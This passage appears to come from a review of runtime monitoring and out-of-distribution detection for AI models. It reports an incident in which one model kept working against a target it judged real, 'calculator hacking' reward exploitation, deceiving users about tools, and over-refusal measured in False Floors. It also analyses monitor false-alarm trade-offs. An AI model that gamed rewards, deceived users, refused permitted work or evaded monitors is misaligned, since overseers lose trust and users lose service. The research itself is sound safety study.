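Anthropic's post does not discuss domain monitors, so the following is an inference from its account. A monitor that compared the opening prompt with earlier test prompts would probably have raised no alarm, because the prompt was ordinary for this kind of test. The network departed from the expected conditions, and a rule that blocked or reported outside connections could have caught this before the model did any harm, much as a position check catches an approach from too far out. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped.

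Tool outputs did contain evidence of the departure later in the runs, and three models reacted to it differently. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then rejected the idea, partly because the system date was in 2026, which it took as a sign of a staged environment. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled incidents and considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. They do illustrate that an agent can misjudge whether conditions are normal even when it has evidence that they are not.

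A monitor on tool outputs might have done better, but it would have had to find six runs among 141,006. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, even a monitor that caught all six would also have flagged about 141 ordinary runs. People could review that many afterwards, but stopping each one automatically would be more disruptive. The network rule makes that choice unnecessary.

### Comparing populations of use

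For a runway network, a lack of test evidence is reason enough to reject an input. The same policy would make a general-purpose model reject many requests it would have answered correctly. If 30% of requests are of untested kinds and the model gets 5% of those wrong, rejecting them all discards 19 correct answers for every error it prevents. The developer can instead use the comparison to find which kinds of use lack tests, and then test them.

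Comparing a population of conversations with an evaluation set can reveal gaps even where single requests are impossible to judge. Suppose 2% of conversations concern disputes between tenants and landlords, while an evaluation set of 5,000 questions contains none. A single question about a deposit looks ordinary. But if the evaluation set reflected actual use, about 100 of its questions would concern such disputes, so their absence can't be chance. Bohacek and colleagues' coverage measure could find such gaps automatically if a developer applied it to both a sample of conversations and the evaluations. A comparison of broad topics could still miss an untested task within a well-tested topic.

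Williams and colleagues go further and draw the test from actual use. They take conversations with an existing OpenAI model, cut each off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Other models then grade the replies for misbehaviour. Coverage depends largely on how many conversations are sampled. By the 3/n rule, for example, finding no cases of a misbehaviour in about 100,000 conversations rules out a rate above 0.003% of replies.

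The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. For categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Where it could be compared with the company's usual collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the collection 54%.

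Predicting the actual rates for GPT-5.4 was harder. The table gives the number of categories in which the simulation came closer than each alternative.

| Change in the category's rate | Closer than the usual difficult prompts | Closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor below 1.5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward in training that the designers had not intended. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in replies to users was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

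The researchers then distinguished the error caused by using older conversations from the error caused by imperfectly copying the working environment, including its tools. With a perfect copy, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what people asked between releases therefore mattered much less for this traffic than the state of the tools, which a monitor of user messages would not capture.

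The traffic was also a fairly easy test, since it came from ChatGPT and excluded business customers, developers' applications, OpenAI's coding agent and any conversation with an attached file. The method can't anticipate uses that begin only once a more capable model is available, and the study counted misbehaviour, not wrong answers in general. An outside group could repeat the study with public conversations, which gave weaker but still informative predictions.

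### Signals inside the model

A language model could serve as its own monitor by declining to answer whenever it cannot answer reliably. *AbstentionBench* tests one version of this ability with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have a false premise, some have answers that changed after the model was trained, and some lack essential information. One example is how much of a medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Adding the weight would barely change the wording but would make the question easy to answer.

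Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether 20 language models from 2024 and early 2025 abstain when they should. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost no correct abstentions on a set of medical cases. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped. The automatic grading agreed with people 88% of the time, so small differences mean little. Later models may do better.

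The final answer is therefore a poor warning signal, but the model may have computed useful information that the answer leaves out. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the models' reasoning than in their answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but their responses do not state it. A monitor with access to those internal states could give the warning that is missing from the answer.

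Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapt scores from image classifiers to detect hallucinations. Choosing the next token is a classification over the model's vocabulary, so the same kinds of score apply after some modification. The detectors need no extra training and only one answer per question, and the paper reports strong accuracy at finding hallucinations in reasoning tasks, where earlier methods did less well. On the three-region map, this is error prediction using methods from novelty detection. It may be what a user needs, but it does not show whether the request was outside the validated domain.

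Shaheen and Mendelson's activation monitor is designed to detect novelty relative to text from one chosen subject, rather than the whole evaluation set of a general-purpose model. Ganguly and colleagues also warn of what they call a fine-tuning paradox, in which fitting a model to its tasks can break up the neat clusters that make unfamiliar text stand out.

All these methods depend on how much access the user has to the model. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) avoids internal signals because many suppliers don't expose them and because reading them can take a lot of computation even for open models. A bank or an airline that rents a model usually could not monitor its activations, though the model's developer could.

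### An experiment that would decide

Hodge and colleagues base the role of OOD detection in a safety case on an operating domain that engineers have written down. Ganguly and colleagues come close to proposing an equivalent for general-purpose models, using a collection of acceptable prompts instead of a written domain. Williams and colleagues would prefer to forecast misbehaviour across all of a model's use and publish the forecasts, with later checks, in the system cards for new models.

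An experiment could test whether a runtime monitor adds anything. The developer would first register a validated domain, stating the tasks, languages, conversation lengths, tools and permissions it covers, the acceptable error rate, and the supporting evaluation results. The developer would also fix the monitor's score and threshold at this stage. Another team would then choose departures from the domain and keep them secret. These should include new subjects, new combinations of familiar tasks, and a changed permission that the prompt doesn't mention. The team should also add unfamiliar requests that the model handles well and familiar ones that are hard, to distinguish novelty from error.

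Graders who don't know the monitor's scores would judge the answers. The test would measure whether alarms predict a loss of performance, not whether they identify departures from the domain. Suppose the model makes 800 errors on 10,000 requests and every monitor may reject 1,000 of them. Random rejection leaves an error rate of 8% among the accepted requests. If the domain monitor rejects 400 of the errors, the rate falls to 400/9,000, or 4.4%. But a simple estimate of difficulty might remove 390 errors with the same number of rejections, so the domain monitor would have to catch errors that the difficulty estimate misses. The registration should include a simple baseline because the one in Williams and colleagues' study was hard to beat.

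The test should also include the response to an alarm. *False Floors* (2026) argues that judging a safety flag without the controller that acts on it misstates the result in deployment. The paper also reports that the least harmful of 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, which evaluations of harm alone can miss. The drawbacks of a domain monitor would depend on whether it sends flagged requests to a person, asks for clarification or withdraws an agent's permissions.

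The number of kinds of departure tested matters more than the number of requests, because a thousand questions about one new subject are closer to one trial than to a thousand. As with the runway monitor, success on all 20 independently chosen kinds of departure would support a claimed success rate of only about 86%, and only for kinds chosen in the same way. If the monitor failed only on the changed permission, that would suggest moving that check out of the language monitor and into a rule on the tools.
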